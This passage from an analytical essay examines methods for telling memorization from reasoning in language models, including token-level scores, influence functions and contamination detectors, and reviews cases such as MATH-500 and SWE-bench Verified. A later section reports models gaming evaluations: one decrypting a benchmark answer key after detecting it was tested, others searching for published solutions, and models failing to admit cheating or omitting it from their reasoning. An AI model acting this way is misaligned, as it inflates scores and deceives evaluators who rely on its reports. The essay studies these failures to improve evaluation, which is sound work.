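Some published examples are puzzling. For instance, the name in "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" has a ratio of only 3.0. If it met the first condition, the model must have assigned the name a probability of at least 0.3 percent, on average, after random passages. The name of a Watergate prosecutor occurs far less often than that in ordinary text. If the estimates of P(s) are too high, the share of passages that fail the test is also too high.

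The measure also can't distinguish a stored answer from a calculated one. A model that solves the sheep problem gives "260" a much higher probability after that problem than after unrelated text, whether it remembers the answer or works it out. A low ratio suggests pattern completion, but a high ratio could come from either memory or inference.

### Scoring each token of a chain of thought

A model may work out most of a solution and write one number out of habit. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, therefore score every token separately. Their method, STIM, takes the 20 tokens that the model considered most probable at a given point and ranks them twice, by the model's probability and by frequency in the training text. The score is the rank correlation between the two, which for *k* candidates without ties is

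ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (k(k² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. A score of 1 means that the two orders are the same, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

STIM calculates this score from three kinds of frequency. The local score uses how often each candidate follows the words just before it. The long-range score uses how often the candidate occurs with the five most influential tokens in the question, and the mid-range score does the same with tokens from the model's answer so far.

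In one example, a model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" occurred in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The table uses invented figures to show how the local score would work with four candidates.

| Candidate | Model's probability | Rank | Times "appearing" precedes it in the training text | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1 | 900 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 2 | 200 | 3 | 1 |
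| 4 | 0.15 | 3 | 400 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 4 | 100 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. In the real example, the local score was 0.81, the mid-range score 0.24 and the long-range score 0.03. The model may have written 5 because "appearing 5" is a common phrase.

Li and colleagues tested OLMo 2 13B on GSM8K and on tasks such as counting fruit and capitalizing book titles. A model picked out the first faulty step in each wrong solution, so STIM did not have to find it, and GPT-4o marked the wrong tokens in that step. Within those steps, the token with the highest STIM score was wrong 31.2 percent of the time, compared with 14.2 percent for a random token. On GSM8K, the figures were 45.5 and 15.8 percent. The score therefore helps in deciding where to look first, but the highest-scoring token is usually not an error.

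The team also reports that local memorization led to as many as 67 percent of the wrong tokens. That figure is the share of wrong tokens for which the local score was the highest of the three, and one score has to be the highest even when all are low. On ordinary problems, correct steps scored higher than faulty ones, and this reversed only on unusual versions, such as arithmetic in base 2. A model that calculates correctly will also score high whenever the right number is common.

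The frequencies are uncertain. Li and colleagues searched the Dolma 1.7 collection, but Liu and colleagues' description of OLMoTrace lists a different collection as the main training text of the largest OLMo 2 model. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) adds that counts from the search engine used for such work are approximate, because the engine mostly divides text into tokens the way Llama 2 does.

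### Estimating the effect of each document

Frequencies show what is common in the training text, not which documents affected an answer. The direct way to find out would be to train the model again without each document, which is impossible with millions of them. Influence functions estimate the result instead. In simplified notation,

influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ d,

where *d* is the change in the weights that would make the document more probable, *g* is the change that would make the answer more probable, and *H* is the curvature of the training error. A document scores high if learning it moves the weights in a direction that also favours the answer. Dividing by the curvature gives less credit for directions in which the rest of the training text holds the weights in place. For a model with two weights, let *d* be (2, 1), *g* be (1, 4) and the curvatures 1 and 8. The influence is then 2 × 1 ÷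 1 + 1 × 4 ÷ 8 = 2.5. A score of 1 means that the document multiplied the answer's probability by about 2.7.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Scoring the whole training text for a single question would take about as much computing as training the model, so they used a sample of 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens). Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, for which it wrote out its steps. Both models had to find the slope of a line through two points. One model also did two-step arithmetic, and the other solved simple equations. For each question, the team then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

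| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For the reasoning questions, the influential documents mostly showed methods or similar calculations with other numbers. One was a JavaScript function that computes a slope as (y₂ − y₁) ÷ (x₂ − x₁). Documents explaining how to find a slope were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents from one another. Control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning mostly did not show this overlap.

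Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning was unlike retrieval, but they acknowledge that the models may have relied on rare documents that contained the answers and were missing from the sample. Many pages give the height of Mount Everest but few contain a particular sum, so a sample is more likely to miss the sum. The team considers this explanation unlikely, partly because some answers were in the sample and had little influence. Their reply is reasonable for the two-step sums, since they found intermediate results for 13 of 20 questions in lower-ranked documents. They found only three intermediate results for slopes and equations, so the explanation remains possible for those questions.

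### Checking the estimates by retraining

Influence functions assume that training has reached a point where the error can't fall further, which is rarely true of language models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats a score as the model's response to giving a training sentence more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of what would happen if that sentence were removed.

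Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the scores identify the right sentences. They trained small models with and without the sentences that could have taught them certain facts, chiefly those that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They kept only the facts that models learned with those sentences but not without them. On average, the relevant sentences scored higher than others. But among the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact, at most 35 percent mentioned both parts. With one common version of the method and models trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent mentioned only one part, such as Paris without France.

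If larger models behave similarly, an answer's absence from the most influential documents is weaker evidence against recall than it seems. But this would not explain why Ruis and colleagues found answers to factual questions so much more often than answers to reasoning questions, because they used the same method for both.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) deleted whole kinds of training text in *MathaMAGICal*. Their main model, with 152 million weights, learned to multiply and then add. They tested it on problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never occurred in its training text.

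| Text deleted during part of training | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Calculations described in words | 144 |
| Calculations written as code | 139 |
| Single sums | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The small effect of code seems to conflict with the findings of Ruis and colleagues, but the code here consisted of calculations with particular numbers, while the JavaScript function works for any two points. The worked examples also had the same format as the test, so a model without them may have failed because it had not learned the format.

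Lee and colleagues also tried a different estimate that tracks a document's effect through each step of training. Over a full training run of a smaller model, its predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with the results of retraining. Over stretches of 100 steps in the main model, the correlation was at least 0.86. The ranking of individual pieces of text did not hold in a new training run, even when the training text was the same, so a list of influential documents may apply to only one run.

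### Whether using a learned procedure is copying

Suppose a model learned the slope formula from a dozen web pages and uses it to work out that the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) has a slope of 3. This is arguably close to copying, because the difficult part, the method, came from those pages. The model only has to recognise a familiar kind of problem and put in the numbers, and it may fail on a kind of problem that no page covered.

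Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, provide some support for this view. They trained OLMo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on those problems and on the other half, but did not rise on TrueDetective, a related test. The model seems to have learned how to solve MuSR problems without becoming better at reasoning about stories in general. However, its accuracy on TrueDetective was close to chance from the start, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement.

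The web pages need not contain the answer 3, though, so the model still has to calculate it, as in the sheep problem. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) shows that a general description can be enough to learn from. Its models trained on the code of some short programs without any examples of their output, and on other programs with both code and examples. They could then often run the first set of programs on new inputs. For Qwen3-14B, training on one program's code worked as well as training on up to 100 examples of its use, although the models were more reliable when the code was in the prompt. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026), models that learned invented algorithms only in Python could also use them in other programming languages, so they had learned more than the text of the Python code.

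The two sides can agree that the model learned the method from its training text and inferred the answer. For someone who wants to know whether the model can handle new numbers, the inference is what matters. To credit the model with inventing the method, we would need evidence that it hadn't learned the method from any document, and searching the training text for the answer can't provide that evidence.

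### Training text that outsiders cannot search

For most commercial models, only the developer can carry out these searches. Ruis and colleagues could study Cohere's Command R because several of them worked at the company. Li and colleagues knew of only two model families with fully open and searchable training text, OLMo and Pythia, and Pythia solved fewer than 5 percent of GSM8K problems. The choice has since widened a little. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes OLMo 3 and Apertus as state-of-the-art models whose developers have released all their training data.

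Even with access, researchers have to leave things out. Ruis and colleagues ignored the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and they treated attention as fixed, as attribution graphs do. Prior-aware memorization needs only a sample of the training text and the model's probabilities, but Tiwari and colleagues have tested it at scale only on models without instruction training. The commercial models most people use have had instruction training, and outsiders have no sample of their training text.

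## Test answers seen in training or found during the test

Researchers who don't have the training text can still question a model about a published test, or read the record of what it did during the test. Either method may show that the model had access to an answer, but that is not yet evidence that it copied the answer, because three separate claims are involved. The table applies these claims to the sheep problem.

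| Claim | What it means | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the item | The problem was in its training text | It can finish the problem after reading only the beginning |
| It stored the answer | It can give 260 without working it out | It gives 260 before the problem has stated all the numbers |
| It used the stored answer | This particular 260 came from memory | It still answers 260 when Seattle has 30 sheep |

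A model may have read a problem in training without memorizing the answer, and a model that has memorized the answer may still work it out by multiplication.

### Detectors that need no training text

The most direct test cuts a question short and has the model continue it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. One of them begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, continued with the original wording, "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question, about divisors. Many questions could begin that way, so an exact match is strong evidence that the model had seen this one. A match is weaker evidence when the opening is longer, because the model has less to guess. Llama's rate of exact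 matches rose from 0.6 percent with the first 40 percent of each question to 17.8 percent with the first 80 percent.

This test doesn't require access to a model's probabilities or weights, but the model has to continue raw text. A chat service may instead reply that the question is incomplete.

For multiple-choice questions, researchers can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to supply it. Reasoning that finds the right answer rarely produces the exact wording of a wrong one. The test requires only ordinary access to a chat service. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tried it on six models with 513 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14.2 percent of the time and matched at least half of its words 45.8 percent of the time. The researchers also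 hid one word of each question, and concluded from both tests that the models had memorized 72.5 percent of the questions.

That conclusion is much too strong. Wrong options often follow from the others: if three options are "I only", "II only" and "both I and II", the fourth is probably "neither". A missing word is often obvious from its sentence. The researchers compare their results with very low rates for random guessing, but questions the models can't have seen would be a more useful comparison.

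One of their results also looks like a scoring error. DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced an option or a word exactly, yet it had the most partial matches (76.6 percent). The researchers attribute this to "distributed memorization", but it seems more likely that the scoring software misread the model's replies, because the model answered only 29 percent of a sample of unaltered MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options.

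CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, examines a whole dataset at once. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the observation that showing a model one item from a dataset usually helps it predict another. If the model already knows the dataset, the added item has little to teach it and may disrupt memorized sequences. For each item *x*, the method computes

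Δ(x) = average log-probability of the tokens of *x* after another item − average log-probability of the same tokens alone.

The score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. If an added example lowers the model's confidence on 30 of 100 items, the score is 30 percent. To compute the score, the researcher needs the probability that the model gives to every token of a supplied text, which open models provide but many commercial services do not.

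Zawalski and colleagues tested the method on 13 models whose training text is known. A dataset from the training text scored higher than an unseen one in 99.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 76 to 90 percent for three older methods. Most unseen datasets scored below 20 percent, though some very varied ones reached 60 percent. They suggest treating scores above 80 percent as a warning and comparing lower scores with other models' scores on the same data.

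Even a very high CoDeC score doesn't show that a model saw the test items. When the team trained a model on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had not seen. CoDeC therefore detects familiarity with a kind of text, which is closer to pattern completion than to recalling a stored answer.

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, applied CoDeC to five small models.

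| Dataset | Pythia 1.4B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Falcon3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (source of MATH-500) | 14.9% | 26.3% | 45.9% | 51.2% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | 1.3% | 21.2% | 28.2% | 34.9% | 78.1% |
| GSM8K+ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pythia is useful for comparison because its training text is older than MATH and GSM8K. Senatorov and colleagues infer from the other scores that models can solve much of MATH by recall. The scores don't support a claim that strong, since unseen datasets can also reach 60 percent and CoDeC doesn't test whether a model can recall an answer.

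The zeros, by contrast, understate how much of the text a model may have seen. GSM8K+ keeps the word problems of GSM8K but gives the arithmetic operators new meanings, which the prompt explains. A model that had seen the original problems would therefore have seen most of this text too. The added example probably helped every model by showing it the unfamiliar format. Zawalski and colleagues warn that formatting changes can lower the score even for text that was in the training data.

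### Qwen2.5-Math-7B and MATH-500

In 2025, several groups reported large gains on MATH-500 after training Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning. This method rewards the answers a model writes and makes it more likely to write what earned a high reward. Even random rewards raised the scores of Qwen models, though not those of Llama models. One explanation was that Qwen was so strong in mathematics that almost any training would bring out its ability, and another was that it had memorized the questions.

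To look for memorization, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60 percent of each question. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math (2022) | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets are newer than the Qwen2.5 models. The drop to zero on them is better evidence of memorization than the comparison with Llama, because a model that was merely good at predicting mathematical prose should have completed a few of the new questions. The Minerva problems had been public since 2022, yet the model could complete hardly any of them, so publication alone does not mean a model has stored a question.

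Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 questions correctly. It need not have stored the answers, because it could have restored the missing text and then solved the problems. Wu and colleagues found that the solutions they inspected were coherent, and that some included Python code that was never run. They take this as a sign that the training text contained worked solutions. That is a reasonable inference, but Qwen could also have learned to set out solutions this way from other problems.

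The reported gain also arose partly because the original model did worse with the chat format that researchers commonly used for testing. Much of the improvement only brought the trained model up to the accuracy the original already had without that format.

To see what rewards do when memory can't help, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They trained the model on 700 of them and tested it on another 300, once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step ones. The answers are long decimals that a model rarely gets exactly right, so they gave partial credit. For a model's answer *a* and a correct answer *b*, the reward was in effect

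r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1).

If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 199.5 earns a reward of about 0.75 and an answer of 190 earns 0.475. Training with these rewards steadily improved the model until it outperformed the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

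Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had worked on MATH-500 because of contamination. Their experiment makes this likely but doesn't rule out other explanations, because random arithmetic is a different kind of task from competition problems, as well as being new. For example, random rewards might strengthen a habit of writing solutions as code, which could help with competition problems but not with long decimals. Training and testing on new competition problems would be a closer control.

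They also propose that random rewards strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. The training method discourages a token's probability from moving more than 20 percent from its earlier value in one update. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push it past either one about equally often. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit can correct it, and that correction is always upward. Strengthening likely tokens could bring out memorized solutions, but it would do the same for a procedure that the model had learned well.

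The case undermines MATH-500 scores as evidence that training improved this model's reasoning. Training with correct rewards did improve its results on expressions it had never seen, so the case doesn't show that the model can't reason or that reinforcement learning can't help.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability from 2024. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write the change. Hidden tests check the result. The original fixes are public because the projects are open source.

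OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required a function name that did not appear in the task description.

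Such flaws make contamination easier to detect. If the tests require a detail that is missing from the prompt, a model that passes probably learned that detail in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only. The model's chain of thought mentioned this parameter and dated it to about version 4.1 or 4.2. The model could hardly have worked out the name, so this is good evidence that it used stored information. That information may have come from Django's release notes rather than from the test or its solution.

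OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three models about every task, for 15 turns each. GPT-5 knew the reference solutions, and another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. OpenAI published one example for each model.

| Model | What the prompt revealed | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
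| Gemini 3 Flash | Only the task's identifier | Details of the report, and the fix with its line numbers |
| GPT-5.2 | Most of a one-sentence summary | A two-line fix in the right function |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The behaviour that the fix stopped | The code that the fix deleted, with its comment |

Gemini's example is the most convincing, because the identifier contains no information about the bug. GPT-5.2 had much more help. Its prompt included the requirement that a function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, which nearly determines the fix. The model's answer also differs from the reference solution, although OpenAI calls it an exact match. The model put the new lines before a step that looks for the username under another name, whereas the reference has them after it. However, the model did include a condition about missing passwords that wasn't in the prompt.

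Claude quoted code that was in Astropy, an astronomy library, before the fix. Any model taking the test could read that code. The quotation shows that Claude had stored part of Astropy's source code, but it is weaker evidence that Claude had stored the solution, because the prompt had already described the behaviour that the fix removed.

OpenAI gives examples of recall but not the share of tasks that each model could reproduce. An earlier study, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025), measured how often models could recall something simpler, the path of the file that needs changing. According to the summary in Song's *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), models recalled the path up to 76 percent of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53 percent for files from outside the test. The 53 percent suggests that models can often guess a path without having seen the task. The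 higher rate on SWE-bench may come from memory of the tasks, but also from general familiarity with widely discussed projects such as Django.

To estimate the effect on scores, *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it classed as contaminated and recalculated the results of the ten leading entries. Their success rates fell by less than a tenth on tasks rated at under an hour of work, but by more than a fifth on tasks rated at one to four hours. *BenchChecker* concludes that models rely more on memory as tasks get harder. But scores would also fall if the removed tasks were easier than others with the same time rating, so the drop alone doesn't prove recall.

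OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, another test built from software projects. OpenAI searched this test for contamination too and found some, but the cases were rarer and no model reproduced a complete solution.

### Identical solutions in separate sessions

Song proposes a way to detect recall in commercial models without access to their probabilities. The model solves the same task five times in separate sessions. If it has memorized the solution, it should write the same one every time, and if it is reasoning, its solutions should vary. The contamination score is

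score = 0.5g + 0.3(1 − d) + 0.2(1 − σ),

where *g* is the average similarity of the five solutions to the reference, *d* measures how much they differ from one another, and σ is the standard deviation of their similarity to the reference. Song counts a score of 0.6 or more as contamination.

Song tested Claude Opus 4.6 on nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On the Django task that Gemini had recited from its identifier, Claude wrote the same solution five times, with a similarity of 0.911. The score is 0.5 × 0.911 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.956. The table compares this task with three others.

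| Task | *g* | *d* | σ | Score | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11099 | 0.911 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.956 | 5 of 5 |
| astropy-7606 | 0.283 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.641 | 0 of 5 |
| pytest-7571 | 0.414 | 0.581 | 0.018 | 0.529 | 0 of 5 |
| astropy-13236 | 0.297 | 0.451 | 0.023 | 0.509 | 0 of 5 |

The formula weights consistency heavily. A model that writes the same solution every time scores at least 0.5 even if that solution has nothing in common with the reference, and a similarity of 0.2 is then enough to reach 0.6, as happened with astropy-7606. Song suggests that the model had memorized a different solution, perhaps from an online discussion, but it may just have made the same mistake five times.

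The premise that reasoning produces varied solutions is doubtful for easy tasks. The fix for django-11099 replaces a single symbol in each of two search patterns, and a programmer who understood the bug would probably make the same change every time. Output length also affects how often two runs match. Song used a setting at which the model nearly always picks its most probable token, so outputs differ only because of small irregularities in the computation. Suppose these give each token a 0.1 percent chance of differing between two runs. Two outputs of 154 tokens, the length for the shortest task, would then be identical 86 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for two outputs of 1,200 tokens. The outputs that Song attributes to reasoning averaged between 1,084 and 1,424 tokens.

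The model passed the tests in all ten attempts at the two tasks that Song labels as pure recall, and in none of the 35 attempts at the other seven. The score may therefore separate tasks that are easy for the model from tasks it can't do, rather than recall from reasoning. To distinguish these explanations, Song would need equally easy tasks that are newer than the model.

Song also treats the absence of an explanation as a sign of recall. The model began with code in all 15 attempts at the tasks classed as contaminated, and with some analysis in the other 30. But two-hop questions show that a model can combine facts without writing any steps. A written explanation doesn't rule out recall either, since Qwen2.5-7B wrote a full solution to a question it had restored from memory.

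The better evidence for memory is that Claude's solutions to the two Django tasks fitted the project's files even though it had seen only the bug reports. It must have known Django's code quite precisely, but that doesn't show it knew the fixes.

The statistical result is weaker than it appears. Song reports that three contaminated tasks all scored higher than six uncontaminated ones, which would happen by chance once in 84 times (p ≈ 0.012). But Song used the model's behaviour in the same experiment to decide which tasks were contaminated. If we instead use the three tasks Song suspected beforehand, astropy-13236 ranks below two of the other six, and the same test gives 4 in 84 (p ≈ 0.048).

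Claude Opus 4.5 had recited the old code from the task astropy-13236 to OpenAI. Opus 4.6 wrote five different solutions to the same task, and Song concludes that the earlier label was a false positive. Opus 4.6 may instead have memorized the old code without this helping it find the fix. The results fit both explanations and, with only nine tasks and one model, give little reason to prefer either.

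### When published solutions give no measurable advantage

Contamination doesn't always raise a score. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected 272 university-level proof problems from textbooks and exams and reworded them. An AI research agent then searched the web for solutions, finding them for 88 problems and finding none for 126. The researchers left out the other 58 because the results were unclear. Five models wrote proofs, which specialists graded from 0 to 1.

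The average grade was only 0.017 higher for problems with solutions online, and the share of proofs that passed was 1.1 percentage points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. If published solutions had been the main reason for the models' success, we would expect a larger gap.

The result doesn't rule out a moderate advantage. The five proofs of each problem are not independent, so the comparison rests on 214 problems rather than more than a thousand proofs. If the problems' average pass rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on the gap would be about 8 points either way, and a true advantage of 9 points would still be compatible with the data.

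The two groups may also differ less in exposure than their labels suggest. An agent can miss a solution that was in the training text, such as one in a textbook, and a solution on the web may not have been in that text. The researchers also didn't assign problems to the groups at random, so a difference in difficulty could hide an advantage. The result is evidence about whether available solutions helped, not about whether the models had seen them.

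*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern for two older tests of everyday reasoning. It flagged up to about half of the items as contaminated but found no meaningful effect on any model's performance. On ten of the 13 tests it examined, however, contamination significantly improved the scores of at least some models. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect for each test and model. Reddy M and Karmakar did not do this when they estimated that contamination raised MMLU accuracy by about 4 points. They multiplied accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, so their formula would give a gain even if the models had made no use of what they had seen.

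### Answers found while the test runs

A model that can search the web or use a computer may find an answer during the test, even if it hasn't stored it. This happened on BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information online. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), the model detected that it was being evaluated, identified the test and decrypted the answers. It needed inference to get to the answers, but it copied them from a document it found during the task. A correct answer obtained this way is evidence that the model is resourceful, but it isn't evidence of the ability the test was meant to measure.

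Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguish finding an existing solution from gaming the grader, in which a model exploits a weakness in the scoring without solving the task. Only the first is copying, because a model that games the grader neither copies an answer nor infers one. Both inflate scores, so audits often count them together as cheating.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 security challenges from past competitions. A model passed a challenge by finding a hidden piece of text. Each model tried every challenge once under each of three sets of instructions, and could always search the web.

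| Instructions about cheating | Passes | With signs of cheating | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 78 | 132 |
| Solve the challenge legitimately | 204 | 30 | 174 |
| The same, with a warning of automatic failure | 185 | 11 | 174 |

Without instructions, 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The second row covers 21 models because one run was invalid.

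The researchers counted a pass as cheating if the transcript showed any sign of it, such as a search for a published solution. They didn't have to show that the model found or used the solution, so the 37.1 percent is not the share of answers that the models copied. The first set of instructions also didn't forbid such searches, so a model may have treated them as an ordinary way to use its tools.

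The other two rows suggest that models often looked for answers they did not need. The number of clean passes, meaning those without signs of cheating, rose from 132 to 174 when the instructions ruled cheating out. Without such instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 had 19 passes, only eight of them clean, and Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated 2.4 times. When told to solve the challenges legitimately, it had 20 passes, all of them clean. That rise of 12 clean passes is larger than the variation between single runs, which they estimate at about four challenges. For this model, the 2.4 figure is a better measure of how often it looked for answers than of how far its score overstated its ability. Some other passes may have depended on the answers found, since the total fell from 210 to 185 under the strictest instructions.

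Even a model that passes without searching for anything may have reproduced a solution it learned in training rather than reasoned its way to one. The challenges come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and people had published solutions to them.

Earlier audits reported much lower rates, partly because they counted differently. Hamin and Edelman found that cheating had produced a successful solution in at least 0.3 percent of their logs for the same collection of challenges. Their figure is a share of all attempts rather than of passes. The 78 passes in the larger audit are 15.4 percent of 506 attempts, which is still far more. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the remaining difference mainly to their broader definition of cheating and their use of a condition without instructions against it.

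### What transcripts reveal and what they miss

The answer to a security challenge is the same string of characters whether the model broke into the system or read the answer on a web page. The transcript, which records the model's searches and commands, can show the difference, so evaluators need to read it before treating a pass as evidence of ability. Kouremetis and colleagues had a language model review each transcript, ran a program that looked for suspicious patterns, and had a person settle the disagreements. They added the program because the language model tended to overlook signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the transcripts in their audit averaged about 111.

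The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses both software and human review. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), it reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its security tests. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its monitoring software may miss some attempts. It says that, to its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected its published results, but reading more transcripts the same way couldn't confirm this.

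Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their chains of thought either. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, rarely wrote any reasoning about the action that broke the rules. An evaluator who read only the written reasoning would have missed many cases that were visible in the record of actions.

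A model that recalls a solution from training leaves no such record, because it doesn't have to search for the answer or open a file. Its transcript may look like the work of an expert who saw the answer quickly. Usually the transcript contains no sign of recall, though occasionally the written reasoning reveals it, as when GPT-5.2 recalled which version of Django had introduced a parameter.

A transcript can show that a model opened a page containing the solution, but not whether the model used it. The model may already have been close to the answer, or may have opened the page only to check its work. Evaluators can test this by running the task again with the page blocked. If the model still succeeds, it didn't need the page, although it may have remembered the solution from training. Evaluators can't block what a finished commercial model remembers in the same way.

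## Problems that had no published answer

Researchers can ensure that a trained model doesn't copy a whole correct answer by asking it a question that no one has answered correctly yet. Confirming that no such answer exists can be difficult, as OpenAI found in October 2025.

### Erdős problems that were already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in 2023 because he had trouble keeping track of which were solved and which were forgotten (Quanta Magazine, 2026). His online catalogue contains 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to the research group Epoch AI.

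In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney entered one of the Erdős problems into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper that had already solved it. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find papers that solved nine more and partially solved another 11. Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then claimed in a post that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that he had not known about, and Weil deleted the post.

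GPT-5 had copied from documents it found during the task and had cited them. The mistake was to assume that "open" in a catalogue meant no solution existed.

Checks became stricter after this. When OpenAI announced its next major result in May 2026, it also published remarks by outside mathematicians, including Bloom, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Epoch AI built a benchmark from the Erdős problems to make claims about them more rigorous. The mathematician Terence Tao started a web page that records how AI tools contribute. Within months, these tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved", mostly by finding literature, though in many cases a model had combined existing theorems.

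Even when no paper contains the answer, a model may have had a good deal of help.

| What the model may have used | How to check |
|---|---|
| A paper that specialists overlooked | Search the literature for the solution's main idea |
| A published solution to a closely related problem | Compare the two proofs step by step |
| Known results that nobody had combined | Trace each step to its source |
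| A search through very many candidates | Count the attempts and the computing time |

The model could have copied the whole answer only in the first case. In the second, it may have copied much of the method. Combining known results is inference as defined here, and so is applying a learned procedure. In the fourth case, the model may need little insight if a program can test the candidates.

### Questions with unpublished solutions

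The surest way to know that an answer is unpublished is to get the question from someone who has kept the answer private. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research. They had proved each answer in roughly five pages or less, and no proof had appeared online, in a talk or in any other public forum. They excluded any question for which an AI system found an earlier answer. They published the questions with encrypted solutions and released the solutions on February 13, 2026.

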